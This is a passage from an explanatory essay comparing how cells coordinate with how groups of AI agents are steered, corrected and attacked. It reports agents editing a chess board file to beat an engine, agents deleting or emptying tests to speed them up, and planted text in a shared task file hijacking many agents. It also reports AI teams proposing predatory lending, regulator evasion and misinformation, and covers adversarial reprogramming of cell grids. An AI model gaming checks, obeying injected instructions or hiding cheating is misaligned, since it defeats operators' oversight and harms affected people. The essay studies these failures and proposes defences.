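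In the first version, many of the pictures grew out of control or died away if the program ran longer than it had in training. Mordvintsev and colleagues then trained the network on its own finished pictures, so that it learned to hold them steady, and finally on pictures with pieces missing. After that, the lizard regrew erased parts.

No cell contains a copy of the lizard. The target is spread through the network's 8,000 values, with no separate setting for it, so changing the lizard into a fish means retraining the network. The lizard is like the ball's resting place at the bottom of a very complicated bowl, rather than the temperature set on a thermostat.

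In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) gave the cells an extra code for the desired outcome. They could redirect the trained network without retraining it by changing the code while it ran, and this still worked when only some of the cells received the code. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) replaced the neural network with logic gates and found that a handful of gates is enough for cells to form a checkerboard, though it would be odd to say that so small a circuit wants to form one.

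Altering a few of a grid's cells can also change what the whole grid does. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, started with a grid whose cells cover a handwritten digit and exchange signals until they agree which digit it is. The researchers left the trained cells alone and mixed in a minority with a different rule, trained to make the whole grid answer "8" whatever the digit was. The altered cells succeeded by sending ordinary signals, which their neighbours processed as usual. In another test, altered cells made a grid grow the lizard without its tail.

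Randazzo and colleagues could train the altered cells against an exact copy of the normal ones. Cells that had broken at random would probably have had much less effect. But anyone who can download an AI model can practise against it in the same way before approaching a collective that runs on it.

### Committed minorities of AI agents

Language-model agents are open to a cruder kind of rewriting. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) paired agents from a larger group and had each choose a name from a list. Both agents scored points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent encounters, yet the groups settled on a shared name.

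Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name. When there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched to that name. The share needed ranged from a few per cent of the group to more than half, depending on the model and the names involved. The committed agents didn't argue or explain themselves, and the experimenters didn't retrain any of the agents.

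The formula from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, in which agents follow a majority with strength β, shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose a fixed share of the group is committed to always choosing the second option, and the rest follow the formula. If the rest start out agreed on the first option, we can calculate the share of committed agents above which that agreement collapses.

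| Majority force β | Committed share needed to overturn the group |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 9% |
| 2 | about 16% |
| 3 | about 24% |

With β at 2 and a committed share of 20%, the ordinary agents drift slowly at first. After seven rounds they still lean towards the old option by about 54 to 46, and if the committed agents leave then, the old convention recovers. After eight rounds the ordinary agents lean towards the new option by about 64 to 36, and they finish the switch even if the committed agents leave. The committed agents act like the push I, which also had to be strong enough and last long enough.

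This calculation is much simpler than the experiment, where agents never saw the opinions of the whole group. An agent's choice of name is also easy to change, since it has no reason to prefer one beyond its habits and the reward for matching. Agents would presumably resist more if the committed minority wanted them to delete a customer's files. That difference is worth measuring on current models, since the ones Ashery and colleagues used are several generations old.

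### Correcting the group and hijacking it

When the members of a group all respond to a lasting shared state, changing that state redirects the group without changing the members' own rules. This lesson from the worms can be stated without goal words, and it holds whether the electrical or the chemical account is right. It also applies to AI agents, which will act differently when a task file they all read changes. The stronger lesson, that someone can write in any target they like, requires a separately stored target. The evidence that flatworms have one is incomplete, but a group of AI agents can be given one.

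Suppose 200 agents share a file that tells them to make a company's software tests run faster, and they have started deleting slow tests. An operator can add "without removing any tests" to the file, and every agent that reads it will get the new instruction. But the agents may also have left hundreds of notes that recommend deleting tests, and new agents will read those too. The correction may then work like the push of 0.3, with the old behaviour returning as soon as the operator stops repeating the instruction. The operator should also clean up the notes, then check that the change lasts without reminders.

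An attacker can use the same route. If one agent copies text from a malicious web page into the shared file, the text becomes an instruction to all 200 agents and remains after that agent has stopped running.

The cryptic worms suggest that a group can seem normal until something disturbs it. For example, the altered text might affect only new agents, while those already running carry on as before. Operators could test for this by copying the shared memory, starting new agents from the copy in a closed environment, and watching what they do. If an altered memory led a new group astray 23% of the time, matching the rate in the worms, a single restart would miss the problem 77% of the time. It would take twelve independent restarts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

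How a group stores its target affects how easily the target can be corrected or attacked. If the target is one file, an authorised person can change it quickly, but so can anyone else who gains access. If it exists only as a convention among the agents, neither an attacker nor the operator can change it in one place, and the operator may have to add a committed minority of agents to shift it. For anything important, a file that agents can read but not change, with a record of every edit, seems the better choice.

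## Cells that learn or solve new problems, and the case for leaving means to the parts

An operator who controls an AI collective's task file still has to decide whether to list every step or name only the result and let the agents work out how to reach it. Levin recommends naming the result, because he thinks tissues work that way. This lesson seems to depend on cells having more than coupling or a stable shared state, since leaving the means to the parts makes sense only if they can find them.

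### "Build an eye"

In the frog experiments that produced extra eyes, the researchers injected RNA for ion channels and left the rest to the embryo, without specifying which genes each cell should switch on. Pezzulo and Levin add that sometimes only a few cells received the RNA, and these recruited untreated neighbours to help complete a lens. They describe the resulting voltage pattern as a prompt that means "build an eye". They conclude that a designer can set goals for the whole and let the parts, which know nothing of those goals, work out the solutions.

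But a short instruction can lead to an elaborate result in two ways. A builder who hears "build a garage" designs one to suit the site. A vending machine delivers a snack at the press of a button, but it can't adapt if the snack gets stuck. A frog embryo already has a process for building eyes, so the voltage pattern might only trigger that process, as the button does. Evidence that cells resemble the builder has to come from cases where they learn or where the usual process isn't available.

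### Rules that leave nothing in common

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, gives similar advice based on a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on what cells can do. He measures intelligence by how little data and energy a system needs to adapt. He argues that living things do better than today's AI on this measure because they delegate adaptation to their parts. A body's cells and organs adapt too, whereas the hardware beneath a computer's software usually stays fixed.

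Bennett distinguishes delegating work from distributing it. Food stamps and a universal basic income could give the same resources to the same people, but food stamps give recipients less choice about how to use those resources. Armies delegate when a commander states the intention and lets the unit closest to events depart from detailed orders. He presents such examples as aids to intuition, not as proof.

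The proof concerns systems built in layers, such as cells, organs and organisms. The behaviour of one layer leaves a certain number of possibilities open, n, and the layer above builds its own behaviour out of these. Each thing the upper layer can express is a selection from the n possibilities, so it can express at most 2ⁿ things. Bennett's theorem, which he calls the Law of the Stack, turns this count into a limit on adaptability:

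u + c ≤ 2ⁿ

The number of outputs that count as correct in the upper layer is c, and u is the upper layer's adaptability, meaning how many further options its least restrictive correct policy leaves open. If the lower layer leaves only two possibilities, u and c together can't exceed 4, so a rigid lower layer prevents the upper layer from being flexible.

The theorem sets an upper limit that a system might not reach. The limit also rises so quickly that it seldom matters. With 20 possibilities at the level below, it is above a million. An organisation that gives its members more freedom might not use any of that freedom.

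Another of Bennett's results is more useful for writing rules for AI agents. He says a group has a collective identity if at least one policy suits every part. Suppose three agents must agree on a data format. The billing agent can use formats P, Q or R, the reporting agent Q or R, and the archive agent R or S. Only R suits all three. If a manager then forbids the billing agent to use R, billing and reporting can still share Q, and reporting and archive can still share R, but the three have no format in common. Bennett uses the word "splinter" for a subset that can still agree, and he compares splintering to cancer.

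He calls this a formal analogue, not a claim about biology, and it fits the biology badly. A tumour typically starts when a cell line loses a restraint, not when the body places contradictory demands on its cells. The proof also gives no reason for a splinter to grow or compete. It only concerns the options that sets of parts have in common, so it would apply equally to three people trying to agree on a date for dinner.

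Bennett advises designers to impose the weakest constraints that still produce the behaviour they want. He accepts that constraints can be too weak to hold a group together, and that deciding which ones are strictly necessary involves value judgements.

### Training cells with breaks

Students usually remember more from several short study sessions than from one long one. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, tested for this effect in two lines of human cells. The cells carried an added gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. The gene's switch responds to CREB, a protein that helps neurons form lasting memories. "Training" meant pulses of one or both of two drugs that activate signals inside the cell, and the amount of luciferase afterwards stood in for memory. Four spaced pulses produced more luciferase,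 for longer, than a single pulse.

According to *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a post about the study on its publisher's community site, the single pulse lasted as long as the spaced pulses put together but activated several cell components involved in memory formation less strongly. The equal total duration made the comparison fair in one important respect. Kukushkin and Carew (2024), who supervised the work, chose the drugs based on earlier research with neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*.

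One of the cell lines comes from a neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, so "non-neural" describes the kidney cells better. A glow after training also doesn't show that a cell will behave differently the next time it meets the drug, which is what learning normally means.

A simple mechanism can produce this effect. A dry sponge held under water for a minute absorbs hardly more than one held there for ten seconds, but dipping and wringing out a sponge four times moves almost four times as much water. Suppose a signal inside a cell works similarly. While the drug is present, the signal closes 63% of the remaining gap to its maximum every three minutes. After the drug is gone, the signal loses 63% of its strength every ten minutes. The gene's total output is proportional to the signal's strength added up over time.

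| Training | Output while the drug is present | Output while the signal fades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pulse of 12 minutes | 9.1 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
| Four pulses of 3 minutes, far apart | 4.4 | 25.3 | 29.7 |

The spaced pulses produce 57% more output because the signal fades four times instead of once. Real cells have a longer chain of signals, but this imaginary cell shows a spacing effect without recognising a pattern. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by varying the rhythm of the pulses. If the cells only add up a saturating signal, its measured rates of rise and fade should predict the output for any new rhythm.

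A bolder claim is that single cells can learn associations. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria, their food, into cultures of single-celled *Paramecium*. Later the cells gathered on the wire even when it was clean. Critics replied that leftover food in the water could explain this. In 2021 Samuel Gershman and co-workers reassessed the old experiments and argued that biologists had dismissed such evidence too readily, and that cells may store memories in molecules inside them. A convincing new experiment would need a control group that receives the same wire and the same food at separate times. If that group gathers on the clean wire just as often, the cells have not learned to connect the wire with food.

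### A circuit that gets used to a signal

The evidence for simpler learning in single cells is better. In *Engineering Basal Cognition*, Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026) report that recent studies have confirmed early claims that *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, responds less to a harmless stimulus after many repetitions. They also asked how few parts a cell would need for this, and designed gene circuits that engineers could build into the bacterium *E. coli*, but so far they have only simulated the circuits.

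In their circuit for habituation, a signal molecule activates a receptor, which switches on both a visible output and a "memory" protein that blocks the output. The output breaks down quickly, but the memory protein breaks down slowly, so it builds up over repeated pulses of the signal. If I is the amount of memory protein, the output gene runs at a fraction 1/(1 + I²) of its unblocked rate. Suppose each pulse adds 1.5 units and a tenth of the total breaks down before the next pulse, which roughly matches the settings in one of their simulations.

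| Pulse | Memory protein when the pulse begins | Output rate when the pulse begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.57 | 13% |
| 4 | 3.66 | 7% |

Pulses that come too far apart have little effect, because the protein fades between them. With one more protein and some rewiring, the circuit's response grows with repetition instead of shrinking. Pla-Mauri and Solé report that such circuits can also reproduce the spacing effect. All these circuits work far more slowly than nerve cells.

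Surama Biswas, Levin and co-workers looked for memory in published models of natural gene networks. In their simulations, they treated some genes as places to apply a stimulus and others as responses. Many of the models showed memory, and some showed conditioning, in which a stimulus that at first had no effect triggers the response after being paired with one that already did. The networks' connections did not change, so the memory must lie in the state the network had reached, as it does in the switch that stays at +1 after a push. These are predictions from models, and applying the same sequence of stimuli to living cells would test them.

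Together, this evidence makes a fair case that cells change with experience in ways that depend on what the experience was. A short description without goals covers the same cases, so saying that cells literally have goals adds nothing yet. Levin's lesson also needs a different kind of ability, because a cell that ignores a signal it has met four times has not found a new way to do anything.

### Kidney tubes made from fewer cells

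Pezzulo and Levin's best example of a tissue finding new means comes from newts, which the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied in the 1940s. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally shows eight to ten cells around a central channel. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells, but the animal and its tubules stay the normal size because they contain fewer cells. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the channel. Pezzulo and Levin stress that this is a different mechanism, since several cells form a ring by communicating with one another, while a single cell does it by bending its internal skeleton. They see the tissue as reaching a fixed anatomical goal by whichever means the situation allows.

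A dynamical account has to explain both the number of cells and the shape, and the number is easier. If growth slows as the total amount of tissue increases, cells of twice the volume will stop multiplying when there are half as many of them, without anything counting them. As for the shape, the cells of a tubule stick together along their sides but not on the face that lines the channel, so a row of them closes into a ring when its two ends meet. One very large cell can form a ring by joining its own two ends. In the smallest blood vessels a single cell often wraps round to make the tube, so newts already do this. Salamanders with extra sets of chromosomes also occur in nature, so big cells may not be a new problem for the species.

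Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by raising newts with giant cells and disabling the machinery that bends those cells. On the dynamical account, the tubules should then fail to form. If tubules of the normal size formed by another route, and by a third when researchers disabled the second, it would be hard to believe that the tissue had only a fixed stock of mechanisms. The more often this happened, the more the tissue would resemble a person who wants to get warm and tries closing the window, then turning on the heater, then going to a neighbour's house.

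### Heads that grow back in barium

The second example seems to involve a problem that no ancestor had met. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes, and flatworms in water containing barium soon lose their heads. They then grow new heads that work normally in the same water. Pezzulo and Levin report that the adapted heads differ in the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands.

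In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) draw the strong conclusion from this that the cells must have some general method for solving problems. They argue that worms don't encounter barium in the wild and that there isn't enough time to find the right genes by trial and error. The argument sounds compelling because there are about 3 × 10³⁶ ways to pick ten genes out of 20,000.

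But cells face a search that large only if they start with no link between the problem and the remedy. People sweat in saunas, although sweating evolved long before saunas existed, because the body responds to its own temperature regardless of what heats it. Barium probably disturbs quantities that cells regulate all the time, such as membrane voltage and calcium. If a cell changes the activity of its ion-channel genes until those quantities return to normal, it will cope with barium as well as with more familiar causes. Such a cell is a control system with a stored target, which goes beyond the dynamical reading, but it doesn't have to work out a solution.

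Trial and error is also possible. A flatworm has many thousands of stem cells, which can take on different patterns of gene activity at the same time. If the cells with unsuitable patterns die and the others build the head, the worm has a solution that no cell looked for. The explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Gene activity while the head regrows | Response to other unfamiliar poisons |
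|---|---|---|
| General problem-solving | Cells try changes and abandon those that don't help | Worms adapt to many unrelated poisons |
| Existing regulation | Similar, direct changes in every worm | Worms adapt only if the poison disturbs something they already regulate |
| Selection among cells | Cells differ widely at first, then most patterns disappear | Depends on whether some cells happen to tolerate the poison |

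Researchers could collect the first kind of evidence by measuring gene activity in individual cells every few days. The second kind may be more informative, because a general ability should show up on more than one problem.

Hartl and colleagues describe the event partly in terms of goals. Their worm senses its condition, compares it with a preferred one, and changes its gene activity until it reaches "a new attractor region". That last phrase doesn't imply a goal, since it could also describe where a rolling marble settles.

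Tadpoles with an eye on the tail give clearer evidence of flexibility. Pezzulo and Levin report that these animals can learn tasks that depend on light, even though the eye's nerve runs to the spinal cord and not directly to the brain. But tadpoles have brains, and brains are already known to be able to learn to use unfamiliar signals.

### Numbers that sort themselves

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) helps show how much it proves if researchers can describe a system as pursuing a goal round obstacles. It is an unusually clear case because every detail of the system is known. Zhang and colleagues used sorting algorithms, which are short procedures for putting a list in order. Normally one program moves all the numbers, but they gave each number, which they call a cell, its own copy of the rule. In the simplest version, a cell swaps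 places with its left neighbour if its own number is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its number is larger. They also made some cells defective.

They report that these arrays sorted themselves more reliably than the traditional versions when some cells were defective. An array could also become less sorted for a while and then more sorted than before, a pattern they call delayed gratification. When cells in one array followed different rules, those with the same rule tended to cluster. None of these behaviors is written explicitly into the code. They use "goal" to mean only a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite challenges.

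An example with four numbers is enough to show how delayed gratification can arise. Zhang and colleagues score an array by the share of cells larger than their left neighbour, always counting the first cell as correct.

| Step | Array | Their score | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 4 and 1 swap | 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 and 1 swap | 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
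| 4 and 3 swap | 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

The score drops at the first swap and later recovers to a higher value. But the rule allowed no other swap at that point, so no cell accepted a loss for the sake of a later gain. The drop appears only because the score is based on neighbours. If we count every pair in the wrong order, including pairs that aren't neighbours, the array improves at each step, because swapping two out-of-order neighbours always removes exactly one such pair. On this count the array behaves like the ball in syrup, which only moves downhill.

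This doesn't account for everything Zhang and colleagues observed, since their other rules let cells see or move further. But the neighbour rule tolerates defects simply because either of two neighbours can start a swap, so if one can't, the other still can. This design is useful for AI agents too. If a job stalls whenever one agent fails, the operator can let a second agent restart it.

Cells may cluster because they move at different speeds under different rules, much as walkers and cyclists separate on a long path without preferring their own kind.

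Zhang and colleagues see the arrays as evidence that basic forms of intelligence can appear in very simple systems. One can accept their definitions and agree, but then one can't use the same definitions to show that a tissue has abilities beyond those of a few lines of code. "Delayed gratification" also described the simulated tissue with three stripes, which got worse before it got slightly better. In both cases, the first check is whether the detour remains under another reasonable measure of progress.

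### Winning at chess by editing the board

Levin's lesson, stated without goal words, is that a short trigger can produce a complex result without intervention at each step if the parts already have reliable ways to reach it. The biology is still true when stated this way. The advice suits AI agents if they also have reliable ways to reach results, which we can test by giving them tasks. The nine Claude agents in Anthropic's demonstration chose their own hypotheses and experiments, which is better evidence for delegating research to such agents than findings about newt kidneys.

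AI agents can also cause a problem that the examples from cells don't show. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from AI, told agents based on several language models to win against a very strong chess engine. Some of them, including agents based on OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces so that the engine was losing. Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence as having a fixed goal and variable means of achieving it, a definition they attribute to William James. An agent that can't win by playing and edits the board instead meets this definition very well.

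Bennett's account of over-constraint helps to explain the failure. The agents were far weaker at chess than the engine, so hardly any way to play was both legal and successful. They broke the rules because the instruction mentioned only winning. Bennett's general advice to remove constraints would not have helped, since the constraint worth removing here was the demand to win. Whoever sets tasks for agents should check that at least one acceptable solution exists. If that is hard to check, the instructions should say that "I couldn't do this within the rules" is an acceptable result, and the operator should reward it as one.

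Cells rarely take harmful shortcuts, such as closing a wound by growing without limit, because natural selection removed most of these along with useless tissue patterns. Language-model agents have not gone through comparable selection on the tasks people now give them, so anyone who judges delegation by how well it works in embryos will probably be too optimistic.

Even in bodies, a short trigger works for whoever can send it. Pezzulo and Levin mention wasps whose chemical signals make an oak leaf grow a gall, a structure that houses the wasps' young. The wasps benefit from the oak cells' ability to build it. Similarly, the more capable a group of AI agents is, the more an attacker can do with one forged sentence in its task file.

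An operator can still apply the useful part of the lesson by letting the agents choose their means and checking the result in a way that a shortcut would fail. The agents that had to make a company's software tests run faster began deleting slow tests. Listing every permitted change would prevent that, but it would also rule out improvements that the operator hadn't thought of. Forbidding deletion isn't enough, because an agent could keep a test but remove its contents. Suppose instead that the operator secretly plants 50 faults in the software, and the original tests catch 46. The agents may change the tests however they like, provided that the new version catches at least 46. Deleting or emptying a test that mattered would then lower the count.

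The agents must not have access to the planted faults, or finding them becomes the easiest way to pass. The operator should also replace the faults regularly, because agents that share notes could gradually learn which ones the check contains.

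## Organic alignment and whether more capable parts make a more stable whole

An operator who checks agents' work against planted faults is still controlling them from above. Softmax expects this kind of control to fail as AI agents become more capable. It wants groups whose members keep themselves aligned, as it believes the cells of a body do.

### A company modelled on the body

Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin started Softmax in San Francisco with ten people. Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was interim chief executive of OpenAI for a few days in 2023. Core Memory, a news outlet that interviewed him about the company, described Softmax as part research lab and part "aspiring money maker".

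Softmax's founders call their approach organic alignment. Shear describes it as a group of peers finding their roles in a greater whole while each keeps its individual identity. Softmax expects agents to learn this through multi-agent reinforcement learning in its game worlds. This is hard because each agent is looking for its role while the others change theirs, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. The company first aims to align small groups of agents with one another. Each successful group would then count as a larger, more capable agent and train alongside other such groups, and this would repeat until the agents reached a scale at which they could align with people.

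Softmax gave a technical overview of this method in a July 2025 talk, but it has published little that would let outsiders judge whether the method works. By October 2026, the company's *Essays and research* list had eight entries, including a mission statement, a survey of the field and several philosophical essays. Softmax presents none of them as a report of experiments.

Softmax now runs a platform of multiplayer games. Its *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people to enter players written with their coding agents into competitive leagues, study the replays and improve the players. Users can adjust an agent's prompts and memory or train their own model. The leagues could produce useful data on how agents treat one another, but if a player can climb the table by betraying its partners, the platform will train players to betray.

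### When the subordinate knows better

Softmax argues that control works until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter. If so, control would be most reliable with weak AI, where people need it least.

Suppose a manager answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an assistant answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of questions, and the manager is right in about 69% of those cases, so the assistant should defer. If the assistant improves to 99%, the manager is right in only about 8% of their disagreements, so deferring causes mistakes that the assistant could have prevented.

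This supports Softmax only if the manager and the assistant want the same thing. If the assistant is trying to enrich itself, its better judgement makes it more dangerous, and the manager's veto matters more. Softmax's argument shows that control does harm when the controlled agent has good aims, but people want control mainly because they can't tell whether an agent's aims are good.

The company also favors organic alignment because evolution has most often aligned living things this way. Critics have replied that evolution can't design a system from the top down, so the fact that it hasn't is weak evidence that top-down design works badly. Bodies also have some hierarchy. Hormones from the pituitary gland, under the brain, largely control how much hormone the thyroid releases, and the thyroid's output in turn reduces the pituitary's.

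Some of Softmax's critics think the contrast between organic and hierarchical alignment is too simple for AI as well. Researchers in scalable oversight, for example, use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and hope the supervision will improve as the systems do. If it does, that would also be an adaptive process in which more capable AI becomes better at aligning itself.

### Staying in the basin

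Defending his approach in an exchange on Twitter, Shear argued that agents in a "shared attractor basin" stay aligned more reliably as they get smarter. A basin is the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same attractor. He concedes that every agent has to align itself constantly and that any step can go wrong. He compares the failure of organic alignment to a cancer, in which some parts stop cooperating, and the failure of hierarchical alignment to a coup, in which a subordinate seizes control.

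It is sensible to expect more intelligence to help an agent that really cares about its group notice when it is doing harm. But the claim assumes that the agents start in the basin, the region where greater capability strengthens good aims, and becoming smarter might change the basin itself. Most approaches to alignment hope to find such a region, so Softmax needs a reason to think that its region is larger or easier to reach.

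In the two-cell model, a cell knocked past the midpoint between the two states returns only if its coupling to the other cell is strong enough. Greater capability could strengthen or weaken the coupling between AI agents. An agent that understands the others' messages better might respond to them more accurately, while an agent that can do the whole job alone has less reason to respond to them.

Critics have also asked whether organic alignment would lead agents to adopt cooperative values or only to cooperate while it benefits them. Suppose belonging to a group is worth 50 points to an agent, and it could gain 15 points by cheating once. If the others catch and expel cheats half the time, a cheating agent loses an average of 25 points from expulsion, so it cooperates. If it gets better at hiding and they catch it only a fifth of the time, the average loss falls to 10 points and cheating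 benefits it. An agent that valued the group for its own sake would cooperate in both cases, so observers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by their behavior until hiding became easier.

Shear was asked whether the basin would still be stable if attackers had a large advantage over defenders. He answered that cells try to stay aligned and are good at it, and that the body has an immune system for when this fails. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so an AI that tries to take over everything has already become cancerous. The critic replied that if attack is much easier than defence, the immune system would give a false sense of security. This objection seems right, because calling a takeover cancerous doesn't help anyone stop it. An immune system is also a form of policing, which brings back some of the control that Softmax hoped to do without.

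The comparison with cancer is less reassuring than it may sound. About two in five people in the United States are diagnosed with cancer at some point, even though human defences against it have been evolving for a very long time. The species survives because one person's tumour almost never spreads to anyone else. If organic alignment eventually joined all people and AI agents into one whole, as Softmax hopes, there would be no other bodies to survive a fatal failure.

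### Red button, blue button

Softmax's own essay *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that smarter agents cooperate more. It discusses a poll that spread on Twitter, in which everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only the people who pressed red live.

In a group of ten, everyone survives if six people press blue, but if only five do, those five die. Anyone who presses red survives whatever the others do. Saving everyone with red requires all ten people to press it, whereas blue still saves everyone if four people don't cooperate.

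Agarwal reports that AI models often lean towards blue when they answer quickly. When the same families of models reason for longer, they choose red more often, usually because red is the safe choice for each individual. He warns that the comparison is inconclusive, since models can play different characters and small changes in wording change their answers.

He thinks longer reasoning leads to red because companies train models to reason on mathematics and coding problems, which reward reducing a problem to its formal structure and optimising. To fix this, he proposes what he calls reinforcement learning from social evolution. Agents would train in environments with bargaining, reputation and broken trust to repair, and their reward would depend on staying in forms of cooperation that hold up when there are incentives to defect. He concedes that a world of many agents may not go well. Multicellular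 life has disastrous cancers, human societies have practised mass slavery, and competing AI agents might learn to defect and hide their motives faster.

If Agarwal is right, whether more capable agents make a group more stable depends on which skills improve. An agent can become much better at finding the best move for itself without becoming better at working out what happens when everyone reasons that way. Softmax's claim would then apply only to improvements in the second skill, and today's AI companies mostly train for other skills.

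The original claim would be untestable if its defenders could say that any model that switched to red was never in the shared basin. To test it, someone would have to decide in advance how to recognise agents in the basin. They might require that a group cooperates for a hundred rounds and recovers after a few members make mistakes, then give the agents more time to reason and see whether the cooperation lasts.

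### Cells that lost parts

*A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity* (McShea, 2002) found that the cells of animals and plants are less complicated than cells that live alone, the opposite of what one might expect if more capable parts made more stable wholes. The paper tested the prediction that organisms lose internal parts when they combine into a larger one, because the whole takes over work that each had to do for itself. For example, a single-celled pond organism has to find food, defend itself and reproduce, but a muscle cell has other cells to do most of this for it.

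McShea counted the kinds of parts in cells from published descriptions and electron microscope images. Researchers rarely list everything in a cell, so he assumed that every cell had certain standard parts, such as mitochondria, and counted only the extra ones. He also used several definitions of a part, because it is often unclear where one part ends and another begins. He repeats the averages in *Three Trends in the History of Life* (McShea, 2015).

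| Cells | Cell types counted | Extra kinds of parts, strictest definition | Extra kinds of parts, broadest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 30 | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Land plants | 18 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Free-living single cells | 26 | 1.69 | 5.54 |
| Choanoflagellates | 5 | 0 | 4.60 |

Choanoflagellates, close single-celled relatives of animals, have more kinds of parts than animal cells by every definition except the strictest. The strictest definition counts only parts that float free inside the cell. By that count, choanoflagellates have no extra parts, while animal cells have some, but the comparison included only five choanoflagellates.

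Human red blood cells are an extreme case, since they lose their nucleus as they mature and live for about four months. They have a role in a greater whole, but it would be strange to say they keep an individual identity, as Shear wants peers to do.

McShea sees signs of the same trend above and below the level of cells. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria and have fewer genes than those bacteria had. Insect colonies with more castes tend to have smaller individuals, which typically specialise in fewer tasks. He also notes that humans are less committed to their societies than bryozoans, tiny marine animals, are in some colonies, where members differ in form and share something like tissues. Humans are among the most capable members of any society, and they also quarrel, emigrate and start revolutions.

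McShea's finding that cells in multicellular bodies have fewer types of internal parts than free-living cells counts against the idea that capable parts make a whole stable. It doesn't refute Softmax, because the number of internal parts is only a rough measure of what a cell can do, and cells may have become simpler after their bodies were already stable. McShea favors the explanation that natural selection removed parts that cells no longer needed, but he admits there is no positive evidence for this.

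Cells also gained abilities while they lost parts. Animals have systems of signals between cells that their single-celled relatives lack. So their cells may have become better at coordinating and worse at living alone, and both changes would tend to hold a body together. AI companies are mostly making agents more independent, so that they can complete long tasks without help. Softmax's approach might still work for such agents, but bodies are not an example of it working.

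### Teams of Claude agents

The claim about capability is about AI, so experiments on AI teams provide more direct evidence. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents that used the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

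Ten of the twelve tasks were set in a simulated consulting firm. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and imagined the discussion before writing its own proposal.

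Another AI model scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Shen and colleagues call the second score ethics, but they use it only to measure whether the models behave as their developer intended.

In the remaining two tasks, a manager agent divided a programming job among several coding agents. One team wrote a program to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false stories tended to attract more. The other wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Both tasks were scored by running the finished program, without an AI judge.

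Teams that used Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. The clearest example in Shen and colleagues' blog post about the study is a bank that wants to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, recognising this as predatory lending, and suggested a financial health programme. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically, and included plans for avoiding attention from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

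Shen and colleagues checked whether single agents scored higher on ethics than teams only because they refused more often. Across the tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the difference was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without being told which came from teams also judged the teams' work less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

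The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did those jobs without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped including them in later messages. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The agent that reviewed it had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without comment.

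Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task | How far teams fell below single agents on ethics, Opus 4.1 | Same gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Better agents nearly closed the gap in two settings out of three, which would support Softmax if capability were the cause. But Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4.1 in its training as well as its capability, and Anthropic had specifically evaluated Opus 4.5's safety when acting as an agent. Shen and colleagues can't say which difference mattered. Anthropic also trains its models on a written set of principles, much like the "follow these commandments" approach that Softmax expects to fail. The teams' business advantage in consulting shrank too, from 0.550 to 0.062, so the newer teams may have behaved well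 partly because working as a team changed so little.

Teams of Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both teams and single agents scored low, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues designed the programming tasks so that it was impossible to do well on both goals at once, so we can't infer from the results how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. Their human raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics. The Claude models in the study are no longer the newest, so the experiment would be worth repeating on current ones.

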